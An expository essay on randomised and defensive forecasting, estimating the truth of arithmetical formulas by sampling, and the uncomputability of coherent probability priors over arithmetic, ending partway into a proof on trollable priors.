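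Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. A simple scheme uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each value, it keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts over the occasions when it forecast that value, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A positive total means that the event happened more often than forecast. The total for 0% can never be negative and the total for 100% can never be positive, so if no total is zero, some value with a positive total must be immediately below one with a negative total.

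Suppose that the total is +5 for 40% and −5 for 50%, and the forecaster tosses a coin to decide which of the two to forecast. If the event happens, either the total for 40% moves away from zero or the total for 50% moves towards it, with equal probability. If the event does not happen, the directions are reversed. The totals therefore have almost no tendency to grow on average, whichever outcome the environment chooses, provided that it chooses before seeing the result of the toss. Randomised weighted majority has the same requirement. If the environment can see the forecast first, Dawid's construction still works.

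### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives a deterministic way around this problem that hides nothing from the environment. It describes forecasting as a game with three players. Forecaster announces a probability p, which is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. Skeptic buys or sells tickets at that price to show that the forecasts are bad. Reality then decides whether the event happens, knowing the forecast and the bets.

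Skeptic must announce beforehand how many tickets, S(p), he would buy at each price p, with negative numbers for sales. His gain is S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The only restriction is that S must be continuous, so a very small change in price never makes the number of tickets jump.

Under this rule Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from gaining. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster announces 1, so Skeptic pays a dollar per ticket and cannot make a profit. If Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster announces 0, so Skeptic receives nothing for tickets that may cost him a dollar each. Otherwise S is zero at some price, because a continuous function cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Forecaster announces that price, and Skeptic does not bet.

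For an example, suppose that there have been two rounds. Forecaster said 0.3 and the event happened, an error of +0.7. He then said 0.8 and it did not happen, an error of −0.8. Skeptic suspects that forecasts near 0.3 are too low and forecasts near 0.8 are too high, so he adds up the past errors, giving each a weight of one minus its distance from the new price:

S(p) = 0.7 × (1 − |p − 0.3|) − 0.8 × (1 − |p − 0.8|)

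Between 0.3 and 0.8 this simplifies to 0.75 − 1.5p, which is zero at p = 0.5. Forecaster therefore announces 0.5. Repeating either of his earlier forecasts would give Skeptic a chance to win money:

| Forecast | Tickets Skeptic buys | His gain if the event happens | His gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 21 cents | −9 cents |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.45 | −9 cents | 36 cents |

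If the event now happens, Skeptic records an error of +0.5 at the forecast 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.75 as the next forecast.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, show that a computer can find the price quickly by repeatedly halving the range that must contain the zero. They also derive an error bound. For the weights in this example, the weighted average error around any forecast value is at most 1/√T after T rounds, or 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. The bound holds with certainty, even if an adversary chooses every outcome after seeing the forecast.

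Dawid's sequence still exists for this forecaster, but it no longer does much damage. Vovk and colleagues explain that if Skeptic's bets test calibration finely enough, the forecasts approach 0.5, with some slightly below it and others at or above it. A bettor whose purchases vary continuously with the price must bet nearly the same way on both. But a bettor who buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price would earn at least 50 cents a round on Dawid's sequence. He bets at every price, because his purchases jump from 1 to −1 without passing through zero.

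Forecaster can also use a little randomness against bettors whose rules have jumps. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives the randomised result from the continuous one by blurring Skeptic's bets. If Forecaster adds a small random amount to each forecast, the number of tickets Skeptic can expect to buy changes smoothly with the intended forecast, even if Skeptic's rule has a jump. Forecaster can then look for an intended forecast that makes this expected number zero. The blurring works only if Reality cannot see the random amount before choosing the outcome, so how much secrecy Forecaster needs depends on how finely his opponents can distinguish forecasts.

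Vovk and colleagues tried their method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly. Laplace's rule, which averages over the whole history, would still give about a 25% chance of a one after all the zeros. When the ones began, the new method's forecasts rose but paused around 0.5. This is a single artificial example, but it shows that the method can respond to changes and does more than protect the forecaster's record.

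The guarantee alone requires very little foresight, however. Perdomo and Recht show that if the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the defensive method repeats the previous bit. After T rounds, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. If the bits strictly alternate, this forecaster is wrong in every round after the first and still passes the test. Stricter tests force better forecasts, and Skeptic can also bet on patterns in other information, such as a weather map that Forecaster sees each morning. But the method guarantees only that Forecaster passes the tests he has included.

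For the same reason, defensive forecasting does not overturn Putnam's argument. On its own diagonal sequence, a computable defensive forecaster always gives the actual next bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit every round. Solomonoff's prior would lose no more than a fixed total on that sequence. The defensive forecaster is computable and well calibrated, but it has not learned the sequence.

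Defensive forecasting also works with expert advice. In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, Vovk (2007) uses it to keep the forecaster's total loss within a constant of the best expert's, which matches the guarantee of an established expert-weighting method. The experts may "second-guess" the forecaster by changing their advice in response to the forecast, provided that the advice varies continuously with it. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on a similar continuity condition for logical inductors. A logical inductor sets prices for mathematical sentences, which serve as its probabilities, and revises them in stages so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

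## Estimating how often an arithmetical formula is true

Putnam and Dawid both built their sequences from the forecaster they wanted to defeat. The truths of arithmetic do not depend on anyone's forecasts, but a reader of Yudkowsky's post *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* argued in a late comment that a deterministic method is still not safe with them. The comment cites the logical induction paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, so it dates from September 2016 or later.

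An agent must estimate what proportion of the statements f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(N) are true, where f(k) is a formula about a whole number k, such as "k is even". It may first ask an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly, whether individual statements are true, but it may ask only n questions, far fewer than N. In the examples below, N is a million, n is 4,000, and an estimate fails if it is wrong by 0.1 or more.

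The commenter offered this as a test of the advice to reason from a prior when the distribution of inputs is unknown. The coin-toss prior fails badly because an agent that starts from it cannot learn from the answers. After 4,000 "no" answers, the agent lowers its estimate only to 49.8%, since it still expects half of the other 996,000 statements to be true.

### Why random questions work for every formula

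Suppose instead that the agent picks each number at random and reports the proportion of "yes" answers. Let p be the true proportion. A bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of an error of ε or more:

P(|estimate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To derive this bound, count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, and let d_i be the i-th answer minus p, which is zero on average. Hoeffding showed that for any positive t, the average of e^(t·d_i) is at most e^(t²/8), because the possible values of d_i lie within an interval of length 1. The answers are independent, so the average of e^(t(d_1 + … + d_n)) is at most e^(nt²/8). If the estimate is too high by ε or more, the sum of the d_i is at least nε, so e^(t(d_1 + … + d_n)) is at least e^(tnε). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. The chance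 of such an overestimate is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for underestimates, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

With ε = 0.1 and n = 4,000, the bound is 2e^(−80), or about 4 × 10^-35. The bound does not depend on N, so 4,000 questions would also be enough for a trillion statements. Nor does it depend on f, so it would hold even if an adversary who had studied the method chose the formula, as long as they did so before the agent drew its random numbers.

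A deterministic method with the same guarantee for every f would need 800,000 questions. If the first q answers are all "no", the true proportion could be anything from 0 to 1 − q/N. No single estimate is within 0.1 of both ends of that range until q reaches 80% of N.

Scott Aaronson first defended randomness in the comments with a similar problem, deciding whether a third or two thirds of n bits are ones. A deterministic algorithm may have to check 2n/3 + 1 bits, while checking a fixed number of randomly chosen bits gives the right answer with high probability. Another reader, Don Geddis, objected that the two algorithms were not solving the same problem, since only the deterministic one was always right. Aaronson then switched to the string with a quarter of ones, where both algorithms finish with certainty.

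Geddis's objection also applies to the formula problem, because random sampling can fail there. But a failure rate of 4 × 10^-35 is far below the rate at which computers malfunction. Allowing the deterministic method the same failure rate on each formula would not help it, because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given formula.

### A formula built against a fixed method

A natural deterministic method is to space the questions evenly and ask about 250, 500, 750 and so on up to a million. Its accuracy varies greatly between formulas:

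| Formula | True proportion | Estimate from every 250th number |
|---|---|---|
| k is a multiple of 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| k is even | 50% | 100% |
| k is a multiple of 250 | 0.4% | 100% |
| k is not a multiple of 250 | 99.6% | 0% |

The evenly spaced sample estimates the share of multiples of 3 to within 0.01 percentage points, while a random sample is typically wrong by about 0.7. But the evenly spaced sample fails completely on even numbers. Changing the spacing to 249 would fix the estimate for "k is even" but spoil the one for "k is a multiple of 3", since 249 is a multiple of 3. A reader of the post described the same danger in numerical integration, where evenly spaced samples can all land on the peaks of a wave. Another noted that deterministic spacing often beats random sampling when the function is smooth and has few variables. It does well there because the person using it knows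 something about the function.

The comment also mentions, but does not spell out, a diagonal argument against all deterministic samplers with short descriptions. One version starts by running the sampler and answering "no" to every question. A deterministic sampler will then always ask about the same 4,000 numbers, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. The argument next uses the formula "k is not among the points this sampler queries when every answer is no".

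When we run the sampler on this formula, its first query is the same as in the trial run, and the true answer is "no". Its second query is therefore also the same, and so on to the end. The sampler gets only "no" answers, as it would for a formula that is never true, such as "k is not equal to k". It must give both formulas the same estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them because the first is true of 99.6% of the numbers and the second of none.

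A sampler that reads the formula before asking questions can still give a wrong estimate, because a formula can refer to its own text, by a technique that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. One can therefore write a formula whose truth depends on what the sampler would estimate after reading it and receiving only "no" answers. If that estimate would be more than one half, the formula is false of every number. Otherwise, it is false of the 4,000 queried numbers and true of all the rest. The sampler receives only "no" answers in both cases, and its estimate is wrong.

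To turn this into a probability, the commenter supposed that m random bits determine f and are redrawn whenever they do not encode a formula. With m = 100, any particular formula that fits has a probability of at least 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. A deterministic sampler's bad formula consists of a description of the sampler and a few fixed symbols. If this fits into 100 bits, the sampler's chance of failure is at least 8 × 10^-31, about 20,000 times the bound for random sampling. Asking more questions reduces the random sampler's failure rate exponentially, but it does not remove the deterministic sampler's bad formula. At this accuracy, the bound for random sampling falls below 8 × 10^-31 once n exceeds about 3,500.

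A risk of 8 × 10^-31 does not matter in practice, and the commenter called the diagonal failure one of the least important. The commenter was more concerned that any simple list of questions is likely to be correlated with some simple formulas, because mathematical facts are often correlated with one another. Such formulas can be much more probable than the diagonal one. For instance, if the encoding ignores leftover bits, a formula that needs only 30 of the 100 bits comes up about once in a billion draws.

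### A fixed list that works for every short formula

Jaynes held that a better non-random method always exists but takes more thought to find. For this problem, a counting argument proves that one exists. Draw a list of 4,000 numbers at random. For any one formula, the chance that the list gives a bad estimate is at most about 4 × 10^-35. There are at most 2^100 formulas, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The chance that the list is bad for at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

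2^100 × 2e^(−80) ≈ 0.00005

So fewer than one list in 20,000 is bad for even one formula. Using any of the other lists as a fixed set of questions gives a deterministic method that never fails on a 100-bit formula. Leonard Adleman used the same kind of argument in 1978 to show that, for a broad class of fast randomised algorithms, one fixed set of coin tosses works for all inputs of a given length.

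The diagonal argument still applies to a good list, but the formula "k is not on this list" must then be longer than 100 bits. A good list therefore has no short description in the language of the formulas. Writing it out takes about 80,000 bits, at 20 bits per number. An agent with that much memory could draw a list once by tossing coins, store it and use it for every formula. Chance would then affect only whether the list is good.

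Finding a list without coin tosses is much harder. Such a list can be defined briefly as "the first list that works for all 100-bit formulas", but a list works only if it agrees with the truth of every such formula, and no program can decide truth in arithmetic. If a short program did find a good list, the diagonal formula built from that program would fit into 100 bits, and the list would fail on it.

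The search becomes possible in principle if a program can check each formula within a fixed time. The agent would have to check about 10^30 formulas at a million points each, which would take some 40 billion years at a billion billion checks per second. As with the time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior, the diagonal case takes too long to compute, so it is not a counterexample to the finished list.

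### Replacing coin tosses with computation

Computer scientists study the general form of this problem as the question of whether P equals BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with probability at least 2/3 of being right on every input. Repeating such an algorithm enough times and taking the majority answer makes the probability of error arbitrarily small.

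Fast randomised tests for whether a number is prime had been in use for decades when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test in 2002. One of Yudkowsky's readers said the deterministic test was still too slow to use in practice.

Aaronson explained in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* why most researchers expect P and BPP to be equal. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If no fast algorithm could do noticeably better or worse with these strings than with real coin tosses, a deterministic algorithm could replace a randomised one by running it on every possible seed and taking a majority vote. With 20-bit seeds, this means about a million runs, which is slow but feasible. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed that such generators exist if certain problems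 need exponentially large circuits, which seems to be true but has not been proved.

If this conjecture is true, it helps with formulas that are quick to check. Checking such a formula at the numbers a generator produces is a fast computation, so a generator that works for all fast computations gives about the right proportion of "yes" answers. The conjecture gives no guarantee for arithmetic as a whole, where a formula can describe the generator and every seed it might receive. The agent would also still need 800,000 questions to handle every possible set of answers, because that limit comes from how much it can learn from the oracle, regardless of how fast it computes.

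Short seeds are a weakness in ordinary software too, since many generators, as a reader pointed out, start from only 16 to 32 random bits. A 16-bit seed allows 65,536 different lists of questions, which together contain at most 262 million numbers. If N is ten billion, the formula "k is on none of these lists" is true of more than 97% of the numbers, yet a sampler that uses this generator finds it false every time, whatever the seed. Hoeffding's bound does not apply because the questions are not independent.

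Generators can also fail without anyone constructing a formula to defeat them. One reader vaguely recalled a complicated integral that came out badly wrong because a hidden regularity in the random numbers matched something in the function. Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong documented a similar failure in *Physical Review Letters* in 1992. They simulated the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site on a grid points up or down and neighbouring sites tend to point the same way. Physicists can calculate the exact energy for a two-dimensional grid, so the errors were easy to see.

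Their simulation used Ulli Wolff's method, which starts from a random point, adds neighbours that point the same way with a fixed probability, does the same from each point added, and then flips the whole cluster at once. One popular generator they tried, which makes each new number by combining two of the previous 250, had done well on standard statistical tests. With this generator, the energy was wrong by many times the estimated statistical error, while an older, simpler generator that experts considered worse gave more accurate results. The faint dependence between the numbers had affected how the clusters grew. Running the simulation for longer would have reduced the statistical error but not the error caused by this dependence.

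### Whether arithmetic counts as a telepath

Yudkowsky accepted that randomness helps against an adversarial telepath. The commenter argued that one could maintain that it helps nowhere else only by calling arithmetic a telepath, and then the term "seems to have lost all its meaning".

Geddis had suggested a possible answer years earlier, in his exchange with Aaronson. He held that what matters is whether the algorithm's choices are correlated with the input, for better or worse, and that a pseudorandom generator is good enough if it makes harmful correlations sufficiently unlikely. On this reading, a "telepath" is an environment that is harmfully correlated with the agent's method, even if it cannot read the agent's mind. The even numbers are a telepath to an agent that asks only about every 250th number, because those numbers are either all even or all odd.

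This makes the term consistent but weakens Yudkowsky's intended conclusion. His prediction about real problems assumed that real environments are usually not telepaths. If sorted lists, even numbers and the 1992 simulations all count as telepaths, that assumption is no longer obvious and needs checking for each kind of problem.

A narrower definition preserves more of the original idea. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* quotes a reader, Nominull, who stated the averaging argument with an exception for environments that change according to the form of the algorithm. A telepath is such an environment. If it is shown a good list of 4,000 numbers, it will choose a formula that is false on exactly those numbers, however long the formula has to be. Arithmetic does not respond to the agent. A formula drawn by 100 coin tosses has the same distribution whatever list the agent uses, so the averaging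 argument applies in full, and good lists exist.

The term keeps its meaning under this definition, and the comment still gives a case where randomness is useful without a telepath, because the agent cannot work out which lists are good. Jaynes's "more thought" can require more computation than anyone could carry out, and for arithmetic as a whole, no program can complete the task.

An agent can also use what it knows about an environment while keeping the protection of random sampling. To estimate the proportion of red-haired people in the world, one reader suggested sampling proportionally from Ireland, Africa and everywhere else. Similarly, an agent can divide the million numbers into 4,000 blocks of 250 consecutive numbers and pick one at random from each. For "k is less than 300,000", the estimate is off by at most one part in 4,000, far better than with ordinary random sampling. Hoeffding's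 bound still holds for every formula, because the answers must be independent but don't have to be identically distributed.

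## Assigning a probability to every sentence of arithmetic

An agent that reasons about mathematics without an oracle needs a probability for each sentence, including sentences about its own program. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described the form such probabilities must take to be fully coherent.

A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either the sentence or its negation. PA is not complete. If PA's axioms are true, it can neither prove nor refute "PA is consistent", which Gödel showed how to write as a statement about whole numbers. There are infinitely many ways to extend PA to a complete theory by settling every undecided sentence without contradiction.

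*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains Gaifman's theorem that a coherent prior is always a weighted mixture of complete consistent theories. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. If the theories that contain "PA is consistent" have 70% of the weight, the sentence has probability 70%. All the theories agree on whatever PA settles, including every digit of pi.

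Gaifman also proposed a condition that links a general statement to its instances:

P(for all n, f(n)) = limit, as N grows, of P(f(0) and f(1) and … and f(N))

Coherence requires only that the left side be no larger than the right. Let f(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction from PA". PA can prove each instance by checking the number, so the right side is 1, yet the left side in the example above is 0.7. The other 30% of the weight is on theories in which some number encodes a contradiction, although that number is not 0, 1, 2 or any other number one could write down. These theories are consistent, but they describe structures with extra, "nonstandard" numbers, and Gaifman's condition gives them no weight.

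The condition matters for learning. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(all cases hold | the first N hold) = P(all cases hold) / P(the first N hold)

Suppose a general law starts with probability 0.2. After the agent has checked that the first N cases hold, its confidence in the law is 0.2 divided by the prior probability that those cases all hold. Under Gaifman's condition, this denominator falls towards 0.2 as N grows, so the agent's confidence approaches 1. If the denominator levels off at 0.3, the agent's confidence never exceeds 2/3, however many cases it checks. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that an agent can come to believe a general law in this way exactly when the law satisfies Gaifman's condition and starts with a positive probability.

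### Why no program can be coherent

Suppose that a program could calculate a prior coherent with PA. One could then write another program, D, that contains a description of its own text, just as a formula can. D works in three steps:

1. It writes out the sentence "D prints 1".
2. It calculates the prior's probability for that sentence to within 1/4.
3. It prints 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

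Each step finishes, so D prints something. PA proves the result of any finished calculation, so it proves "D prints 1" if D does and refutes it if D doesn't. If D prints 1, the sentence is a theorem and has probability 1. The estimate in step 2 is then at least 3/4, which makes D print 0. If D prints 0, the sentence has probability 0 and the estimate is at most 1/4, which makes D print 1. Both cases are impossible, so no program can calculate the prior.

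This proof uses very little of coherence. It shows that no program can answer "yes" or "no" to every sentence while answering "yes" to all the provable ones and "no" to all the refutable ones, whatever it answers on the rest. Logicians therefore call the provable and refutable sentences inseparable. A computable coherent prior would separate them, because it would assign every provable sentence a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2.

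The gap between 0 and 1 is essential here. Suppose an agent gives each theorem the probability 1/2 + 2^-n, where n is the length of its shortest proof in symbols. It gives each refutable sentence 1/2 − 2^-n, where n is the length of the shortest refutation, and each undecidable sentence exactly 1/2. A program can calculate these values to any desired accuracy by searching all sufficiently short proofs. Every theorem gets a probability above 1/2, but if its shortest proof has a thousand symbols, the difference is only 2^-1000. Nobody could distinguish that probability from 1/2 without finding the proof or ruling out all shorter ones.

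Putnam's diagonal sequence also did the opposite of what a predictor forecast, but the environment had to produce that sequence. The sentence built from the agent's own program is already part of arithmetic, so the coherence requirement applies to it as it does to every other sentence.

A program also cannot approximate a coherent prior from below, as it can Solomonoff's prior. If it could, it would produce increasingly tight lower bounds on the probabilities of both A and "not A". Since the two probabilities add up to 1, a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. The program could run until the bounds were as close together as required, so the prior would be computable after all.

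### Priors further out of reach

Some coherent priors are much further from being computable than others. A quantity is definable in arithmetic if some formula about whole numbers uniquely specifies it. Every computable quantity is definable, but so are many that no program can compute.

Gaifman and Marc Snir set out an influential framework in 1982. Their language contains arithmetic together with symbols for observations, such as "the nth ball is red". Every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1, so the agent is uncertain only about the observations. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no formula of arithmetic can define a prior of this kind. This follows from Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truths. If a formula could define the prior, one could write an arithmetic sentence stating that its own probability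 is not 1. That sentence would have probability 1 if it were true, which would make it false, and probability 0 if it were false, which would make it true.

Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and proposed calling a prior definable if a formula defines its values on simple combinations of observations, such as "ball 7 is red and ball 9 is not". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic in the language, which was to get usable probabilities for more complex hypotheses.

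Mercier and colleagues trace the difficulty to Gaifman's condition. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every m there is a pair of primes above m that differ by two. For a given m, if there is such a pair, PA proves it, so "there is a pair above m" has probability 1. If there is none, PA refutes "there is a pair between m and N" for every N, so each of these statements has probability 0, and by Gaifman's condition so does "there is a pair above m". Applying the condition again, across all m, gives the conjecture probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The same argument works for any number of "for all" and "there is" clauses. They conclude that a prior coherent with PA that meets Gaifman's condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, including those that PA cannot decide.

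An agent with such a prior has nothing left to learn about arithmetic. Hutter and colleagues avoid this because their prior covers a general logical language and does not presuppose the axioms of arithmetic. It meets Gaifman's condition and gives a positive probability to a wide range of hypotheses, but it cannot do so for every consistent sentence, because some are true only in structures with nonstandard elements.

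According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program's estimates can converge to this prior, even with unlimited time. Part of the reason is that if the agent learns a few basic axioms of arithmetic to which it gave positive probability, its updated probabilities still meet Gaifman's condition and so, by the argument above, match arithmetical truth. Each updated probability is a ratio of two earlier ones, so if a program's estimates converged to the prior, ratios of those estimates would converge to arithmetical truth, and truth would be definable.

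Sawin and Demski's theorem is more general. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), it concerns an agent whose confidence in every true statement of the form "for every n, f(n)" rises towards 1, where a program can check each f(n). Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is a sum of two primes, has this form. If the agent's estimates are computable and their limits meet some plausible coherence requirements, those limits must be arbitrarily low for some short true sentences of the form "for every m there is an n", which is the form of the twin prime conjecture.

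A self-referential sentence shows why. Let S be "for every stage m there is a later stage n at which the program's estimate for S is below 1%". Suppose S is false. Then after some stage k the estimate for S is always at least 1%. This fact about k is a true statement of Goldbach's form, so the agent's confidence in it rises to 1. Since this statement implies that S is false, coherence requires the estimate for S to fall to 0, but after stage k the estimate never falls below 1%. So S is true, which means the estimate for S is below 1% infinitely often and its limit is at most 1%. The same argument works for any other threshold.

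A designer who wants computable estimates therefore has to give up some desirable property. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's condition, so their logical inductors never become certain of some true generalisations.

### A prior that a program reaches only in the limit

Mercier and colleagues make the same choice. They require probability 1 only for sentences that PA can prove, which is coherence in the sense used so far, and construct a prior by a method that goes back to the logician Adolf Lindenbaum. They start with the theorems of PA and go through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic, adding each sentence unless the collection so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. The result is a complete consistent theory. Giving probability 1 to every sentence in it and 0 to every other sentence is coherent.

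Evidence cannot change a prior that assigns every sentence a probability of 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore extend the language with observations, build several complete theories from different assumptions about what the agent will observe, and average them. Observations can then shift weight from one theory to another.

No program can determine in general whether a collection refutes a sentence, but a program can guess and correct its guesses. It starts by accepting every sentence on the list while it searches for contradictions. When it finds one, it changes a verdict and reconsiders the later ones. The verdict on the first sentence can change at most once, while the verdict on the tenth can change up to 1,023 times because the program reconsiders it whenever an earlier verdict changes. Every verdict eventually stops changing, so the estimates converge to the prior. Mathematicians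 call such a prior computable in the limit.

Whenever a user stops the program, the current estimate may be too high or too low by any amount, and the user cannot tell which. The limit of 1,023 changes does not help much, because most of them may never happen and the next one may take longer than the age of the universe. No program can calculate a safe waiting time. If one could, running the estimates for that long would give a computable coherent prior, which the proof with D rules out.

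Mercier and colleagues contrast this with statistics, which also relies on results about the long run. An estimate from random sampling comes with a rate of convergence, such as Hoeffding's bound, so a statistician knows how far to trust a finite sample. Without such a rate, they argue, a long-run result gives no assurance about an estimate at any finite stage.

*Inductive Coherence* raises the further objection that coherence in the limit does not constrain any single stage of the approximation. A program could assign any probability to "this calculation will output 7" until it had run the calculation, and then switch to 1 or 0. But an agent needs the probability mainly for calculations it will never have time to run.

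### Building a theory by drawing sentences at random

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, constructs a coherent prior with an Occam-like preference for short sentences. A simple random grammar generates an endless series of sentences, in which short ones come up more often. The procedure goes through them in order, keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept and discarding the rest. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection. To make the prior coherent with Peano arithmetic, one starts with its axioms in the collection.

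A toy language of three sentences about two programs illustrates the process. A is "program 1 halts", B is "program 2 halts", and C is "at least one of the two runs forever". On each draw, the process picks A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. Any two of the sentences are consistent, but all three together are not, so the process keeps the first two different sentences it draws and rejects the third.

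The chance of drawing A first is 1/2. Of the draws that are not A, two thirds are B, so the chance of keeping A and then B is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of keeping B and then A is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Together they make 7/12, or 35/60. The other pairs follow in the same way:

| Sentences kept | Sentence rejected | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 35/60 |
| A and C | B | 16/60 |
| B and C | A | 9/60 |

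Adding the rows that contain each sentence gives A a probability of 51/60, or 85%. B has about 73% and C about 42%. These probabilities are coherent. For example, C is true exactly when A and B are not both true, and its probability is 1 minus the 35/60 probability that both are true. The probabilities are also a mixture of three complete theories, as Gaifman's result requires. Since the toy language has no negations, the process never reaches the case in which both programs run forever.

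In the full language, a theorem can never contradict the sentences already kept, so the process eventually draws and keeps it. Every theorem therefore has probability 1. Any sentence consistent with the axioms has a positive probability, because it might be drawn first. If the chance of drawing a sentence is about 2^-length, a consistent sentence's prior probability is at least that high.

Checking consistency was easy for three sentences, but no program can do it for all of arithmetic. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, Demski runs the process many times and stops each run when it draws and keeps either A or "not A". After each draw in run t, the program spends t units of time looking for a contradiction and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. The estimate is the fraction of runs that end with A. Later runs catch more contradictions, so the estimates converge to the prior,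 but again there is no guarantee about them along the way.

Demski accepts that an agent with this prior does not become certain of a general law as it sees more instances. The process has some chance of drawing "f(n) is false for some n" early on, and no finite number of true instances contradicts that sentence.

The preference for short sentences causes a different problem, which *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013) credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose an agent learns that exactly 90% of the statements f(1), f(2), ..., f(10^100) are true, and knows nothing else about f. It should give each statement a probability of about 90%. But Demski's process draws f(k) and its negation equally often, so it settles the first statements it reaches as if by fair coin tosses. After about 2 × 10^99 of them, it has used up all the false statements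 that the 90% allows and has to make the rest true. The overall proportion is right, but the process tends to reach statements with short descriptions first. The agent therefore gives a probability of about 50% to f(1), and also to f(k) when k is a huge number with a short formula. In effect, it expects exceptions to be concentrated among the simple cases, although nothing it has learned suggests this.

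*Inductive Coherence* improves the approximation by drawing random programs that print lists of sentences and accepting or rejecting each list as a whole. If some fast program prints an endless list of theorems, the probability that the improved approximation assigns to the nth theorem approaches 1 as n and the number of stages grow together. This holds even if the proofs become far too long to find in that time. A similar result covers pairs of sentences that are provably equivalent. But *Inductive Coherence* gives no reason to expect that the method would settle on 10% for "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7".

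### Reasoning with incomplete logic

Long before anyone proposed these constructions, the statistician Leonard Savage considered in 1967 someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To follow the theory of probability fully, the person would have to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that took the cost of thinking into account. Such a theory would also have to include the cost of deciding whether to calculate, since that decision itself requires calculation.

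I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. Ian Hacking offered another in 1967, in which a person's probabilities have to respect only the implications they have worked out. This allows someone to assign a 10% probability that an uncalculated digit is a 7, but it also allows them to assign a 99% probability to each remote digit being a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues would distrust a reasoner who did the latter, so they ask for more than weakened coherence. They want a reasoner's probabilities to match how often similar claims are true when it has no better information. They also want it to notice that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, and to keep the probabilities of those two outputs from adding up to more than 1 even before it can run the program.

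Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring how incoherent an agent is, not just whether it is coherent. Their measures compare the loss a bookmaker can force on the agent with the size of the bets. Suppose an agent pays 70 cents for a one-dollar ticket on A and 50 cents for one on "not A". Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent is sure to lose 20 cents on tickets with a total face value of two dollars, a rate of 10%. If the prices were 51 and 50 cents, the rate would be 0.5%.

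On this version of the measure, the sensible bettor on a digit of pi does badly. An agent who prices each of the ten possible values at 10 cents is sure to lose 90 cents on one ticket to a bookmaker who knows the digit, a rate of 90%. An agent who guesses one value and stakes everything on it has a rate of 0% if the guess is right and 100% if it is wrong. Averaged over the ten possible guesses, this is also 90%, so the measure gives no reason to spread the probability rather than guess. The guessing agent also cannot work out its own rate without first calculating the digit.

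## Learning from a truthful prover who chooses the order of the theorems

No program can be coherent with PA, but a program can be propositionally coherent, because checking the rules for "and", "or" and "not" on a finite set of sentences is a finite calculation. A propositionally coherent agent starts out ignorant of most theorems and could learn them from a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The obvious method is to treat each new theorem as evidence and update by Bayes' rule. Ideally, the agent's beliefs would converge as the theorems arrive, whatever their order.

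In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski calls a prior trollable if someone, the "troll", can drive an agent's probabilities up and down at will by telling it only true theorems in a chosen order. He shows that every prior is trollable if it is computable and propositionally coherent and gives no theorem probability zero. The last condition is mild, because an agent cannot use Bayes' theorem to update on a theorem it gives probability zero.

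### How true theorems lower a probability

The short proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. Let x be a sentence that the agent is unsure about. The troll looks for a theorem t that the agent would think at most 50% likely if x were true. It then announces "x implies t" instead of t. This is also a theorem, because any sentence implies a theorem.

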